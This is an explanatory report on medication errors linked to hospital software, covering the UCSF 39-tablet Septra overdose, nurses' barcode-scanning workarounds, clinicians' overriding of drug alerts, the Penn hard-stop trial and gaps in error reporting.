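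The potassium errors change how the 81% fall should be interpreted. Without them, the error rate rose from about 17 per 1,000 patient-days in 1995 to 27 in 1997, although the counts are small enough for this to be chance. The whole improvement between those years therefore came from repairing one screen, and these figures give no reason to credit the added decision support.

### A 39-fold overdose

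In 2013, a 16-year-old boy went into the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, for a colonoscopy. According to The Doctor Weighs In's *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, he had a rare condition called NEMO deficiency syndrome, which causes repeated infections. He was supposed to take one tablet of the antibiotic Septra, but the hospital gave him 39.

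The Hospitalist reports that the medication error began with a wrong number in one field. Robert Wachter, the hospital-medicine chief who later wrote a book about the case, told UCSF (2015) that it happened in "a completely wired environment".

The most likely explanation for the 39-fold overdose is a mix-up of units. A typing slip would not easily produce that factor, since an extra zero multiplies a dose by ten. Doctors calculate many children's doses by body weight, so a dose field may accept either milligrams or milligrams per kilogram. If a doctor types 100 to mean 100 mg in total, but the field is set to milligrams per kilogram, the software multiplies the number by the child's weight, and a child who weighs 39 kg gets 39 times the intended dose. A weight of 39 kg would be low for a healthy 16-year-old but plausible for one with a serious long-term illness.

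A default makes such a mistake easier to make. If the software has already filled in the unit, the doctor only has to type a number, and the number looks right. In the baclofen case, too, the software supplied part of the order and the prescriber did not change it.

According to The Hospitalist, the software flagged the dose as excessive at each stage, and each time someone decided to keep the dose. An alert about a 39-fold overdose is only useful if it stands out from the trivial ones that clinicians dismiss all day.

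The tablets then reached Brooke Levitt, a nurse who had worked at the hospital for ten months. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016), the dose seemed large to her, and she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead she scanned the first tablet, and the computer confirmed that the dose was 39 tablets. She wondered whether the boy was in a research program. She unwrapped the tablets one by one, filling half a cup, and he swallowed them all.

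The staff discovered the error only when he complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt "numb all over", MDedge reports. He had a grand mal seizure hours after taking the tablets, but survived.

Levitt's suspicion was correct, but the barcode check helped to overcome it. The scan only compared the tablets with the order, which was for 39, so it could not confirm that the dose was right, though it seemed to. At Bates's hospital, people had caught every bad potassium order that the screen produced. In San Francisco, a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse could each assume that someone else had checked and approved the dose.

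### Hazards in safety reports

To learn how common such errors are, researchers have studied the reports that hospital staff file after something goes wrong. Ratwani and colleagues (2018) used 9,000 reports about children at three healthcare institutions and attributed more than a third of the medication errors to the usability of the electronic record, according to *Exploring the Use of Persuasive System Design Principles*.

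The same review describes a study by Adams and colleagues, who read 2,700 reports by hand. Of these, 1,508 described a medication error associated with information technology, and 750 of those errors harmed the patient. The researchers linked 1,468 of the 1,508 errors, or 97%, to usability. That share is so high partly because they defined usability broadly, to cover data entry, alerts and the way the software supported people's work, which is most of what a clinician does with an electronic record.

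Neither study shows how often a screen causes an error, because the reports do not include the doses that went well. For example, 3,000 reported errors linked to usability would be three per 1,000 doses if the hospitals gave a million doses over the period, but three per 100,000 if they gave 100 million. The reports also miss errors that nobody noticed or bothered to report. A doctor who mistakenly orders 10 mg because the screen lists that dose will not file a report if she does not notice the mistake.

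Even when an error is reported, the report may contain little information about the software. In *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, reviewers could assign a cause in only 403 cases, or 31%, partly because the reports varied so much in format and quality. The most common problems they saw were orders that never reached the right place, wrong doses and duplicate orders.

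### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer software has not removed these hazards. An April 2025 review, *Human Factors and Organizational Issues in Health Informatics*, notes that researchers still report poor usability, particularly in decision support. In January 2026, *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* presented a national survey of Swiss physicians working in different settings with different products. Nearly a quarter had experienced a safety incident related to the electronic record in the previous four weeks. Most of the problems involved ordering and usability, and the physicians judged that some had caused significant harm.

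The survey covered many products, so its results can't be attributed to one bad system. But it measured the share of physicians who reported incidents, and a physician may enter hundreds of orders in four weeks, so the risk per order could still be low. The answers rely on memory, and physicians who had recently struggled with their software may have been more willing to respond. Many of the incidents also involved heavy workloads or multitasking, so it is hard to say how much a better screen design would have helped.

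Few studies have directly tested whether screen design causes medication errors. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance*, from 2023, points out that most research on usability does not examine safety. In one exception, which the Swiss researchers cite, Orenstein and colleagues redesigned the screens for ordering children's blood products. Doctors then made fewer ordering errors, such as setting a transfusion to run faster than 5 mL per kilogram per hour, but safety outcomes did not change during the study.

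## Why did nurses bypass barcode checks, and what followed?

The barcode scan is the last chance to stop a wrong dose. It works only if the nurse scans the right things at the right time, but researchers who followed nurses on their rounds found that the nurses often did not.

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes the intended routine. The nurse scans her badge to log in, collects the patient's drugs and checks the labels against the electronic list. She then scans the drug, scans the patient's wristband, gives the dose and records it. If an alert appears, she either corrects the mistake or overrides the alert and enters a reason. She can also override when she cannot scan, for example because the wristband is missing.

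*Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* (Lichtner and Dowding, 2022) lists several conditions that must hold for barcode checks to protect patients. The wristband must belong to the patient, its code must open that patient's record, and the drug's code must match an order in that record. The nurse must also deal with one patient at a time and finish the checks before giving the dose. If she scans the drug after the patient has swallowed it, the software can detect a mistake but not prevent it.

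### Fifteen ways around the scan

Ross Koppel, the sociologist who had found the 22 order-entry hazards in Philadelphia, joined researchers who were already watching nurses use barcode scanners. They studied five hospitals between 2003 and 2006, shadowing nurses, interviewing 29 of them, sitting in on staff meetings and examining a month of override records. They found 15 types of workaround.

In many workarounds, nurses skipped a step, such as scanning the drug or the patient. In others, they got the software to accept a scan without doing the intended check. Nurses stuck spare copies of patients' wristband codes to carts, doorjambs and clipboards, or wore them on belt rings or as bangles on their sleeves. A spare copy carries the same code as the real wristband, so the software finds a match and gives no alert even if the nurse then goes to the wrong bed. When a dose came in several packages,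 some nurses scanned one package repeatedly, which would miss a different drug in one of the others.

Koppel and colleagues traced the workarounds to 31 causes. Most come down to equipment, workload, software or hospital policy:

| Cause | What got in the way | What nurses did | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The computer cart did not fit into the patient's room | Scanned the drug in the hallway and took only the scanner inside | The nurse cannot see a wrong-patient alert on the cart |
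| Workload | Fetching each patient's drugs separately took extra trips | Carried several patients' drugs at once | One patient gets another's drugs |
| Software | The screen asked for confirmation of the dose right after the scan, when the nurse might still have tablets to crush | Recorded the dose before the patient took it | The chart shows a dose that the patient never swallowed |
| Policy | The hospital stocked 10 mg morphine syringes, though the typical dose was 2 mg | Scanned the syringe and recorded all 10 mg as given | The chart shows more morphine than the patient received |

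The causes often overlapped. A dead scanner battery is a bigger problem on a ward with too few nurses, where nobody has time to find another scanner. Some drug barcodes would not scan because labels reminding nurses to scan had covered them. Nurses could not scan some wristbands because patients had chewed, soaked or removed them.

The override records give a rough idea of which problems were common. At four of the hospitals in December 2005, nurses overrode the drug check for 10.3% of about 308,000 drug administrations and the patient check in 4.2% of cases. A missing or unreadable wristband accounted for about 60% of the patient overrides, and failed equipment for another 22%. The drug override records are less helpful because in more than three quarters of them the nurse reported only that the barcode would not scan, which could mean a torn package, a bad scanner or a software fault. The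 records also don't show when nurses used the spare wristbands, because scanning one produces a match and therefore no override.

These problems outlasted the equipment of the early 2000s. Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, reviewed 11 studies from six countries and found workarounds in eight of them. The causes they list again include dead batteries, damaged wristbands, heavy workloads and scanners that make similar sounds for a completed step and a wrong scan.

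### Errors on Dutch wards

Koppel and colleagues listed the errors that each workaround might lead to, but did not count them. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) reports counts of such errors from four Dutch hospitals.

Three trained pharmacy students accompanied nurses on drug rounds and wrote down how the nurses gave each dose. The observation was disguised, meaning the nurses knew they were being watched but not exactly what the students were recording. Had they known, they might have scanned more carefully than usual. After each round, the students compared their notes with the hospital's procedures to decide what counted as a workaround.

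The students observed 272 nurses giving 5,793 doses to 1,230 patients. The 2018 paper reports workarounds in 66% of the doses, while a later analysis of the same doses gives 62.7%. Procedural workarounds, such as not scanning at all, made up 36% of the workarounds. Another 28% involved trouble scanning the patient, for instance because of a missing wristband.

Doses with a workaround had about three times the odds of a medication error (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). The relative increase in risk is smaller. For example, if 10% of doses without a workaround had an error, this odds ratio would imply errors in about 25% of doses with one.

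Most of these errors were probably not very dangerous. Omitted doses made up 78%, drugs that nobody had ordered 8%, and wrong doses 6%. The students were required to step in if they saw a potentially dangerous error, and they never did.

*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), the follow-up study, examined which conditions predicted workarounds. Nurses used workarounds for 94% of doses on rounds between 6 and 10 in the evening, compared with 54% between 6 and 10 in the morning. After adjustment for staffing and other factors, the odds of a workaround were 3.60 times as high in the evening as in the morning (95% confidence interval 2.11 to 6.14). Workarounds were even more strongly associated with staffing, occurring in 85% of doses when there were six or more patients per nurse and 45% when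 there were five or fewer (adjusted odds ratio 5.61, 95% confidence interval 2.90 to 10.83).

Nurses' experience made no detectable difference to their use of workarounds, which suggests that workarounds aren't mainly a beginner's habit. The staffing result calls for some caution because the four hospitals, which averaged between four and seven patients per nurse, each used different barcode software. The wards with the most patients per nurse may also have had the worst software.

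### Did the workarounds cause the errors?

Observational data cannot establish whether skipping scans causes medication errors. A nurse with eight patients may skip a scan because she is rushed, and give the wrong dose for the same reason. Making her scan would not necessarily have prevented the mistake. The researchers could adjust for the number of patients per nurse, but not for everything else that makes one round harder than another.

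A workaround and an error can have the same cause. If the pharmacy has not sent a drug, the nurse has nothing to scan and the patient misses the dose. An observer might then record both a workaround and an omission, although the missing scan did not cause the omission. Most of the Dutch errors were omissions, so this could explain a good part of the association between workarounds and errors. But the students counted every departure from hospital procedure, including harmless ones, so the most dangerous workarounds could be more strongly associated with errors than the average workaround is.

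Individual cases show that workarounds can lead to errors. *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008) describes reports from Pennsylvania hospitals in which staff had worked around the barcode system or overridden its alerts. Case reports cannot show how often workarounds lead to errors. A better test would change the conditions that produce workarounds on some wards and compare their errors with those on other wards. Van der Veen and colleagues suggest having pharmacy technicians give the drugs on randomly chosen wards.

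The evidence that barcode systems reduce errors overall is stronger. Poon, Keohane and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, observed 14,041 doses at an academic medical center that was introducing scanning. The rate of errors other than early or late doses was 11.5% on units without the system and 6.8% on units with it, a fall of 41%. Errors that could have injured a patient fell by 51%, according to the *Factsheet* (2026) of the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that rates American hospitals on safety. The hospital introduced scanning together with an electronic medication record, so the study measured their combined effect.

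*Information technology and medication safety* (van der Veen, 2018) cites a review that covered three studies in which errors fell after barcoding and one in which they rose. Even when errors fall, scanning may not be the only cause. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning on medication administration* reports on a hospital that introduced scanning along with machine-packed single doses. Potentially harmful errors fell from 3.0% of doses to 0.3%, but nurses scanned only 55.9% of drugs and 13.6% of wristbands, so the wristband check can explain little of the improvement.

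The best direct sign that the scan itself catches mistakes comes from four hospitals in Koppel's study. Over a year, 23,828 alerts about a mismatched drug or patient apparently led staff to change what they were doing. That is nearly four for every 1,000 scans, so a hospital that gives thousands of doses a day could see several such alerts daily.

### The 95% target

One response to skipped scans is to set a target for the scanning rate. The Leapfrog Group's standard requires hospitals to scan both the patient and the drug in 95% of bedside administrations. Hospitals must also have barcode systems in all the relevant units, five kinds of decision support, and at least six of eight recommended practices against workarounds. Leapfrog developed the standard from published research and the experience of an expert panel, according to *Development of the Leapfrog Group's Bar Code Medication Administration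 Standard* (2022).

Leapfrog cannot give hospitals orders, but managers can turn the same scanning target into a quota for their nurses. *The Value of Electronic Medical Record Implementation in Mental Health Care* describes a mental health hospital where managers needed a 95% scanning rate to qualify for the "stage 7" designation of HIMSS, a health technology association. They sent letters to every nurse whose rate had stayed below 90% over six months. They also set up a working group with nurses to find and fix the causes of low rates.

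The two measures may have opposite effects on workarounds. A working group can get a broken scanner replaced, but a letter gives the nurse using that scanner a reason to look for a spare wristband. Kuitunen and colleagues identify comparing and reporting the scanning performance of nurses and units as a barrier to good use of barcodes.

Suppose a ward gives 1,000 doses a week. Before the target, nurses scan both codes for 850 of them, always using the wristband on the patient's arm and always before giving the dose. The recorded rate is 85%, and so is the rate of real checks. Managers then set a target of 95%, and the recorded rate rises to 96%, or 960 doses. But for 140 of these, the nurse scans a spare wristband on the cart. The number of doses with a real patient check is now

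960 − 140 = 820,

or 82%. The ward has gone from missing the target to meeting it while checking 30 fewer patients' identities a week. The software cannot tell the difference, so neither can a manager who looks only at the monthly rate. This is Goodhart's law at work.

The scanning rate also depends on which doses the hospital counts. On a British ward described in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning*, nurses scanned 243 of 294 drug doses before giving them, or 83%. But only 255 of the doses had a scannable barcode, and nurses scanned 95% of those. Eleven of the 12 they missed were injections they had prepared in the medicines room, in most cases leaving the box there. The ward's figures suggest that nurses can reach 95% honestly when the barcodes work.

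TechTarget reports that the share of hospitals meeting Leapfrog's standard rose from 47% in 2018 to 93% in 2025. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because Leapfrog has revised the standard. FierceHealthcare's *Leapfrog Group* describes an earlier version that required seven kinds of decision support instead of five.

There is little evidence on whether such targets increased real checking or only the recorded rate. Hospitals tend to judge their progress by the same recorded rates that they set targets for. *Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit* (Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau, 2025) describes a project that set every nurse a goal of 95% and compared scan rates before and after. *Sustained barcode medication administration rates less than 2 percent* (Boehme, Wohlt and colleagues, 2022) describes a large health system that aimed to keep overrides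 below 2%. Scanning a spare wristband instead of the one on the patient would improve both measures. Researchers could measure a target's effect on real checks by placing observers on the wards, as the Dutch team did to study workarounds, before and after managers introduce the target.

The rise to 93% probably reflects some real improvement. Where the scanners work and every drug has a barcode, scanning properly may be easier than keeping spare wristbands. Leapfrog's additional practices are also meant to address such workarounds, but it is unclear how much of the rise they account for.

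### Workarounds that protect patients

Some workarounds happen because the procedure itself is flawed. A strict rule would require a nurse to wake a sleeping patient to scan a wristband before giving a drug through a drip, or to look for a working scanner in an emergency while the patient waits. Seattle's children's hospital had planned for such emergencies when it introduced order entry. Koppel and colleagues concluded that workarounds could be beneficial, neutral or dangerous, and found none that were malicious.

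Lichtner and Dowding separate workarounds that skip the check of the patient's identity from those that preserve it. If a wristband has come off, the nurse can ask for the patient's name and date of birth, compare them with the band, and then scan it. This breaks the rule, but she still knows that the code belongs to the patient. If she scans a band from the cart without asking, she doesn't know whether it belongs to the patient. Both count as scans, so the scanning rate does not distinguish between them.

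They also point out that even a perfect scan will not catch an order that a doctor entered in the wrong patient's record. Only a nurse who knows the patient is likely to notice, and she has to trust her own judgment over the screen. The nurse with the 39-tablet order in San Francisco would have had to do the same.

The argument that workarounds can protect patients rests mostly on examples and reasoning like this, since Lichtner and Dowding's paper is conceptual and measures no outcomes. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 58 studies and found that few had measured the effects of workarounds. *Evaluating the medication process in the context of CPOE use* (Niazkhani, Pirnejad and colleagues, 2011) concluded that some workarounds in order entry helped keep patients safe and others endangered them.

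Even a helpful workaround can hide the fault that made it necessary. A nurse who works around a dead scanner battery gives her patient the drug on time, but unless she reports the battery, the next nurse has the same problem. One of the health systems in Koppel's study eventually replaced the batteries in every machine at all its hospitals. Changes to the software and hospital policies also reduced several workarounds there.

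## Why did clinicians override safety alerts?

Doctors are often right to override safety alerts, as simple arithmetic shows. Overriding sounds worse than a nurse avoiding the software's check by scanning a spare wristband, because the doctor has seen the warning and gone ahead anyway.

Suppose doctors enter 1,000 drug orders, 10 of which are dangerous. The software flags 90% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 10% of the 990 safe ones. The number of alerts is

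(0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 990) = 9 + 99 = 108.

Only 9 of the 108 alerts, or about 8%, concern a dangerous order. This share, called the positive predictive value, is low mainly because dangerous orders are rare. Catching all 10 dangerous orders would raise it to just 9%, while wrongly flagging 1% of the safe orders instead of 10% would raise it to about 48%. These numbers are invented, but *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a systematic review that found a low positive predictive value for real order-entry alerts too.

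A doctor who overrides every alert is therefore right 11 times out of 12. She may never hear about the twelfth, because a pharmacist catches the order or the patient happens to come to no harm. Reading all 108 alerts carefully would also take 54 minutes, at 30 seconds each. Stopping nine dangerous orders is arguably worth that time, but doctors have to find it in the middle of a busy shift, and most of the alerts are useless to them.

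Overriding alerts out of habit becomes dangerous because a true alert often looks just like a false one. Suppose software detects 90% of dangerous orders, but doctors click through 90% of alerts without reading them and cancel the order for the rest. The software then prevents only about 9% of dangerous orders.

Doctors who read every alert and overrode only the false ones would stop all nine of those orders. They would override 99 of 108 alerts, or 92%, a slightly higher rate than the careless doctors'. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that doctors have stopped paying attention.

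### Override rates

The usual estimate is that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites this range from a 2006 review. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies and finds almost the same range, 46% to 96%.

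In the largest counts, clinicians overrode more than 90% of alerts. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected 3.1 million drug interaction alerts from ten American healthcare organizations in 2016. Clinicians overrode 91% of them, and between 65% and 95% at individual sites. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that the software at two Saudi hospitals produced 323 alerts for every 100 inpatient drug orders. Clinicians there overrode 95% of all alerts.

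Override rates can be much lower. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had screened their drug interaction alerts to minimize unimportant ones. Clinicians there accepted 40% of the alerts.

### Volume, repetition and workload

People use "alert fatigue" for at least two mechanisms. One is overload, in which a clinician gets too much information to separate useful warnings from useless ones. The other is desensitization, in which a clinician responds less and less to the same alert over time. Ancker and colleagues tested both with records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centers in and around New York between 2010 and 2013. The records included about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a flu vaccine.

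The results for reminders fit overload better. For each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood of accepting one fell by 30%. For example, if clinicians who got three reminders per visit, roughly the median, accepted 30% of them, they would accept 0.9 per visit. Those who got five would accept about 15%, or 0.7 per visit. So if the extra reminders caused the drop, sending many more than three per visit reduced the total number accepted. But the study compared clinicians with one another rather than changing how many reminders they received, so the drop could have other causes.

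Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient within the same year. Acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, which made up about a quarter of the reminders.

The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference. The Dutch nurses, by contrast, used far more workarounds when they had more patients each. However, annual totals are a crude measure of workload because they do not show how rushed a doctor was when a particular alert appeared.

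Ancker and colleagues tested whether clinicians became desensitized to reminders over time by following six new ones from their launch. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization. The paper also cites a study of alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

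Drug alerts were harder to study because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the acceptance rate had little room to fall. A clinician who overrode a drug alert once had a 99.9% chance of overriding it the next time it appeared for the same patient. That may be sensible, since the clinician had already considered the question and the answer might not have changed.

Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014), in *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, concluded that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute to overrides. Physicians in their study saw an average of only 1.3 alerts a day but overrode 95.1% of the interaction alerts. Those who saw more alerts did not override a significantly larger share.

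The two studies may be compatible. A doctor who gets only one alert a day will still override nearly all of them if nearly all are irrelevant, so a high override rate can occur without a high volume of alerts. But volume may affect whether the doctor notices the rare alert that matters. The most direct evidence for this is a chart review that Ancker and colleagues cite. Experts looked for interaction alerts that clinicians had been wrong to override, and the only factor associated with these mistakes was the number of noncritical alerts that had arrived at the same time.

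### Right and wrong overrides

Clinicians sometimes override alerts they agree with. For example, a doctor switching a patient from one blood thinner to another may order the new drug before stopping the old one. When the software warns her about the combination, she overrides the alert and then stops the old drug, as she had planned. Wright and colleagues found almost 12,000 overrides in which the clinician's stated reason was some form of agreement with the alert, such as a promise to stop the other drug.

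To separate good overrides from bad ones, researchers have pharmacists or doctors review patients' charts against written criteria. Poly and colleagues collected the results:

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug-drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
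| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The ranges are wide partly because the studies used different criteria and examined different alerts. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, but this shows only that they applied the criteria consistently. Allergy overrides were judged appropriate most often, probably because many recorded "allergies" are really side effects. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) found that 38% of the recorded reactions to opioids did not involve the immune system, and many of these were stomach upsets.

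Even clinicians who override alerts most often are usually right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined eight overrides by each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, and reviewers judged 68% of them appropriate. Results can be worse in hospitals. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) studied a 793-bed teaching hospital where clinicians overrode 73% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. Healthcare Dive reports that about 40% of the overrides were inappropriate.

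Inappropriate overrides can hurt patients. Five of the studies in Poly's review looked for drug injuries, and all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that one study of intensive care patients found a sixfold increase in risk. Some of this association may arise because reviewers are more likely to call an override inappropriate when the patient was already at high risk. Injuries also seem to be rare. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary from a US government patient safety site, describes a study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. The researchers identified seven injuries in the sample they reviewed.

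The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts are less informative than they appear. At the sites Wright and colleagues studied, the most common reason was a promise to monitor the patient or take precautions. But choosing that reason usually did not order any monitoring, so the doctor had to order it separately and could forget. Seven of the ten sites also offered reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as that the patient was not pregnant. Clinicians chose one of these irrelevant reasons about 85,000 times, or 4% of the overrides with a recorded reason. They probably either had not read the alert or just wanted to get past the screen.

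### How the mandate added alerts

Wright and colleagues note that the federal payment rules required drug interaction checks, although the evidence for these was weaker than for some other kinds of decision support, such as adjusting doses for patients with weak kidneys. But interaction checks were easy to install because a hospital could buy a ready-made list of drug pairs.

Purchased alert lists can produce far more alerts than a list that a hospital has trimmed for itself. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had spent two decades refining its own list. In 2015 it moved to a commercial record system with a purchased list, and the drug interaction alerts that interrupted doctors in its clinics rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders. The Brigham already had electronic records, so the mandate did not directly cause this jump. But the jump suggests how many alerts hospitals were likely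 to get if they bought a standard package to qualify for the payments and kept its default settings.

Some prompts came from the federal program. Ancker and colleagues mention a reminder that asked clinicians to record a patient's type of asthma so that the clinic could comply with a federal quality measure. A doctor treating the patient for something else would have had little use for it.

Vendors are often said to have also added alerts because they feared lawsuits. This is plausible, but it is an inference from indirect evidence. If a patient dies from an interaction that the software did not flag, the missing warning is easy to point to, whereas a death caused by too many warnings is much harder to trace. Wright and colleagues list possible malpractice claims as a reason for recording why a doctor overrode an alert, but this concerns the doctor's liability, not the vendor's.

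Hospitals had little reason to remove bad alerts, because switching one off carried some risk and the federal requirement did not reward them for making alerts more accurate. *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems* quotes a participant in an Australian survey of hospital staff who complained of "Too many alerts, hard to take out after we put in". None of the participants offered evidence on whether their own hospital's alerts worked, so they would have struggled to show which were safe to remove.

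Clinicians were in the habit of overriding alerts before the mandate. The review that reported the 49% to 96% range came out three years before HITECH, and one of the studies in Poly's review found that clinicians were overriding about 91% of alerts in late 2000. The federal program probably spread an existing problem to hospitals that had previously used paper.

### The hard-stop trial

An obvious remedy for doctors clicking past warnings is to make it harder to do. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested this on the combination of warfarin, a blood thinner, and Septra, the antibiotic in the 39-tablet overdose. Septra makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed, and Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions proven to matter.

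At the two Penn hospitals in the trial, a pharmacist phoned any clinician who ordered both drugs. Strom's team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to this existing practice or to a "nearly hard stop", in which the software blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes two ways to get past the block: calling the pharmacy, or stating in the alert window that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the second option only seven times.

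The hospital's ethics board was so sure the hard stop would work that it initially questioned whether a trial could ethically leave half the clinicians without it. The board eventually agreed to the trial, on condition that the researchers check for problems every month.

The trial began in August 2006. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes:

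| | Hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts (or orders that would have triggered one) | 194 | 148 |
| Clinicians who triggered them | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The hard stop produced about four times the rate of desired responses. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the groups still differed at the end.

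After about six months, the ethics board stopped the trial because four patients in the hard-stop group had gone without treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient who needed it to prevent infection never got it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The researchers found no sign in the records that any of the four had an infection or a blood clot as a result.

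Strom told Reuters Health that the clinicians had probably been distracted midway and never called the pharmacy, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. If a doctor meant to call and forgot, the trial's main measure would have counted the lapse as a desired response, because the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Some of the 57.2% counted as desired responses may therefore have been failures.

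Four patients out of 52 is about 8%, a high rate for a safety feature. The trial did not measure how many patients the hard stop saved from bleeding, and whether the board was right to stop the trial depends on that number. Strom and Schinnar conceded that they could not say whether the benefits outweighed the harms. David Bates argued in an editorial that the patients denied the antibiotic faced a greater risk from the delay than from the combination, because the antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections.

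The two hospitals went back to the pharmacist's call. Penn Medicine reported that some 300 patients a year still received both drugs, in some cases for good reason, such as treating people with HIV. Strom concluded that hospitals should save hard stops for orders with no legitimate exception, such as prescribing the acne drug isotretinoin, which causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. A doctor can dismiss a false alarm from an ordinary alert with a click, but a mistaken hard stop can leave the patient without treatment for days.

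In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a milder approach. They randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts about combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers, which also raises the risk of bleeding. One group got the vendor's standard alert, which needed no reply, and the other got a customized alert that they had to answer before continuing.

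The customized alert did no better than the standard one. Clinicians gave the desired response to 25% of the customized alerts (114 of 464) and 28% of the standard ones (154 of 560). After adjustment, the odds of inappropriate ordering were 1.22 times as high with the customized alert, but the 95% confidence interval, from 0.69 to 2.16, is compatible with either alert being better. Doctors used to dismissing alerts can presumably answer one more question without thinking about it. Some doctors may instead have thought the painkiller was worth the risk. The two trials don't cleanly compare hard and soft alerts, though, because they involved different drugs and control groups.

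### Alerts in recent studies

Alerts still burdened clinicians in 2026. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, reviewed research up to August 2026 and listed alerts that call for no useful action among the burdens on nurses. In a qualitative study from February 2026, *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as soon as they opened a patient's chart to do something else. Another participant reported no fatigue, because the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them.

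The most detailed recent figures come from Masud and colleagues' study of drug allergy alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. In 2023 the software produced 101,492 of these alerts for 9,111 patients, and clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. The ordered drug was the same as the one on the patient's allergy list in only 9.7% of alerts, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of alerts, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the warning, and in 52% the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded.

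Masud and colleagues suggest the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts for this reason. That assumes the patients tolerated earlier doses of the drug, but a record that a nurse gave a dose does not by itself show how the patient reacted.

Physicians at the hospital said they often knew when a false alert was coming and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default option, to dismiss it. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about recorded reactions that were potentially life-threatening, such as anaphylaxis, and 98.9% of those about milder ones. The similar rates could mean that doctors overrode alerts by habit, or that they read every alert and nearly all the life-threatening ones were false too. The study did not review charts to find out.

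## What happened to reports of software-related errors?

When an alert fails to stop a bad order, someone may still notice the mistake and report it. The report is most useful if it reaches someone who can fix the fault, who often works for the software company rather than the hospital.

Suppose a nurse finds that a patient never got the chest scan his doctor ordered last week. She can ask the doctor to order it again, which is quickest but leaves no record of the problem. If she calls the help desk, a technician may re-enter the order and close the ticket without finding out what happened to the first one. If she files a safety report, a reviewer may classify it as a "delay in treatment", which is accurate but doesn't mention the software.

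A hospital that gets several such reports may spot the pattern and contact the vendor. The vendor's engineers must then reproduce the fault, which is hard without a screenshot. They may decide that the software works as designed and that the hospital set it up incorrectly. If they do find a fault, they may fix it for one customer without telling the others. The hospital can also report the problem confidentially to a patient safety organization. Some states, such as Pennsylvania, require hospitals to report safety events, but no general federal rule requires vendors or hospitals to report injuries linked to medical record software.

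Error reports often lack useful information when they are first filed. In *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, two pharmacists read 2,522 reports of ordering errors from six sites. They judged that 1,308 (51.9%) were related to computerized order entry, but could assign a cause in only 31% of those.

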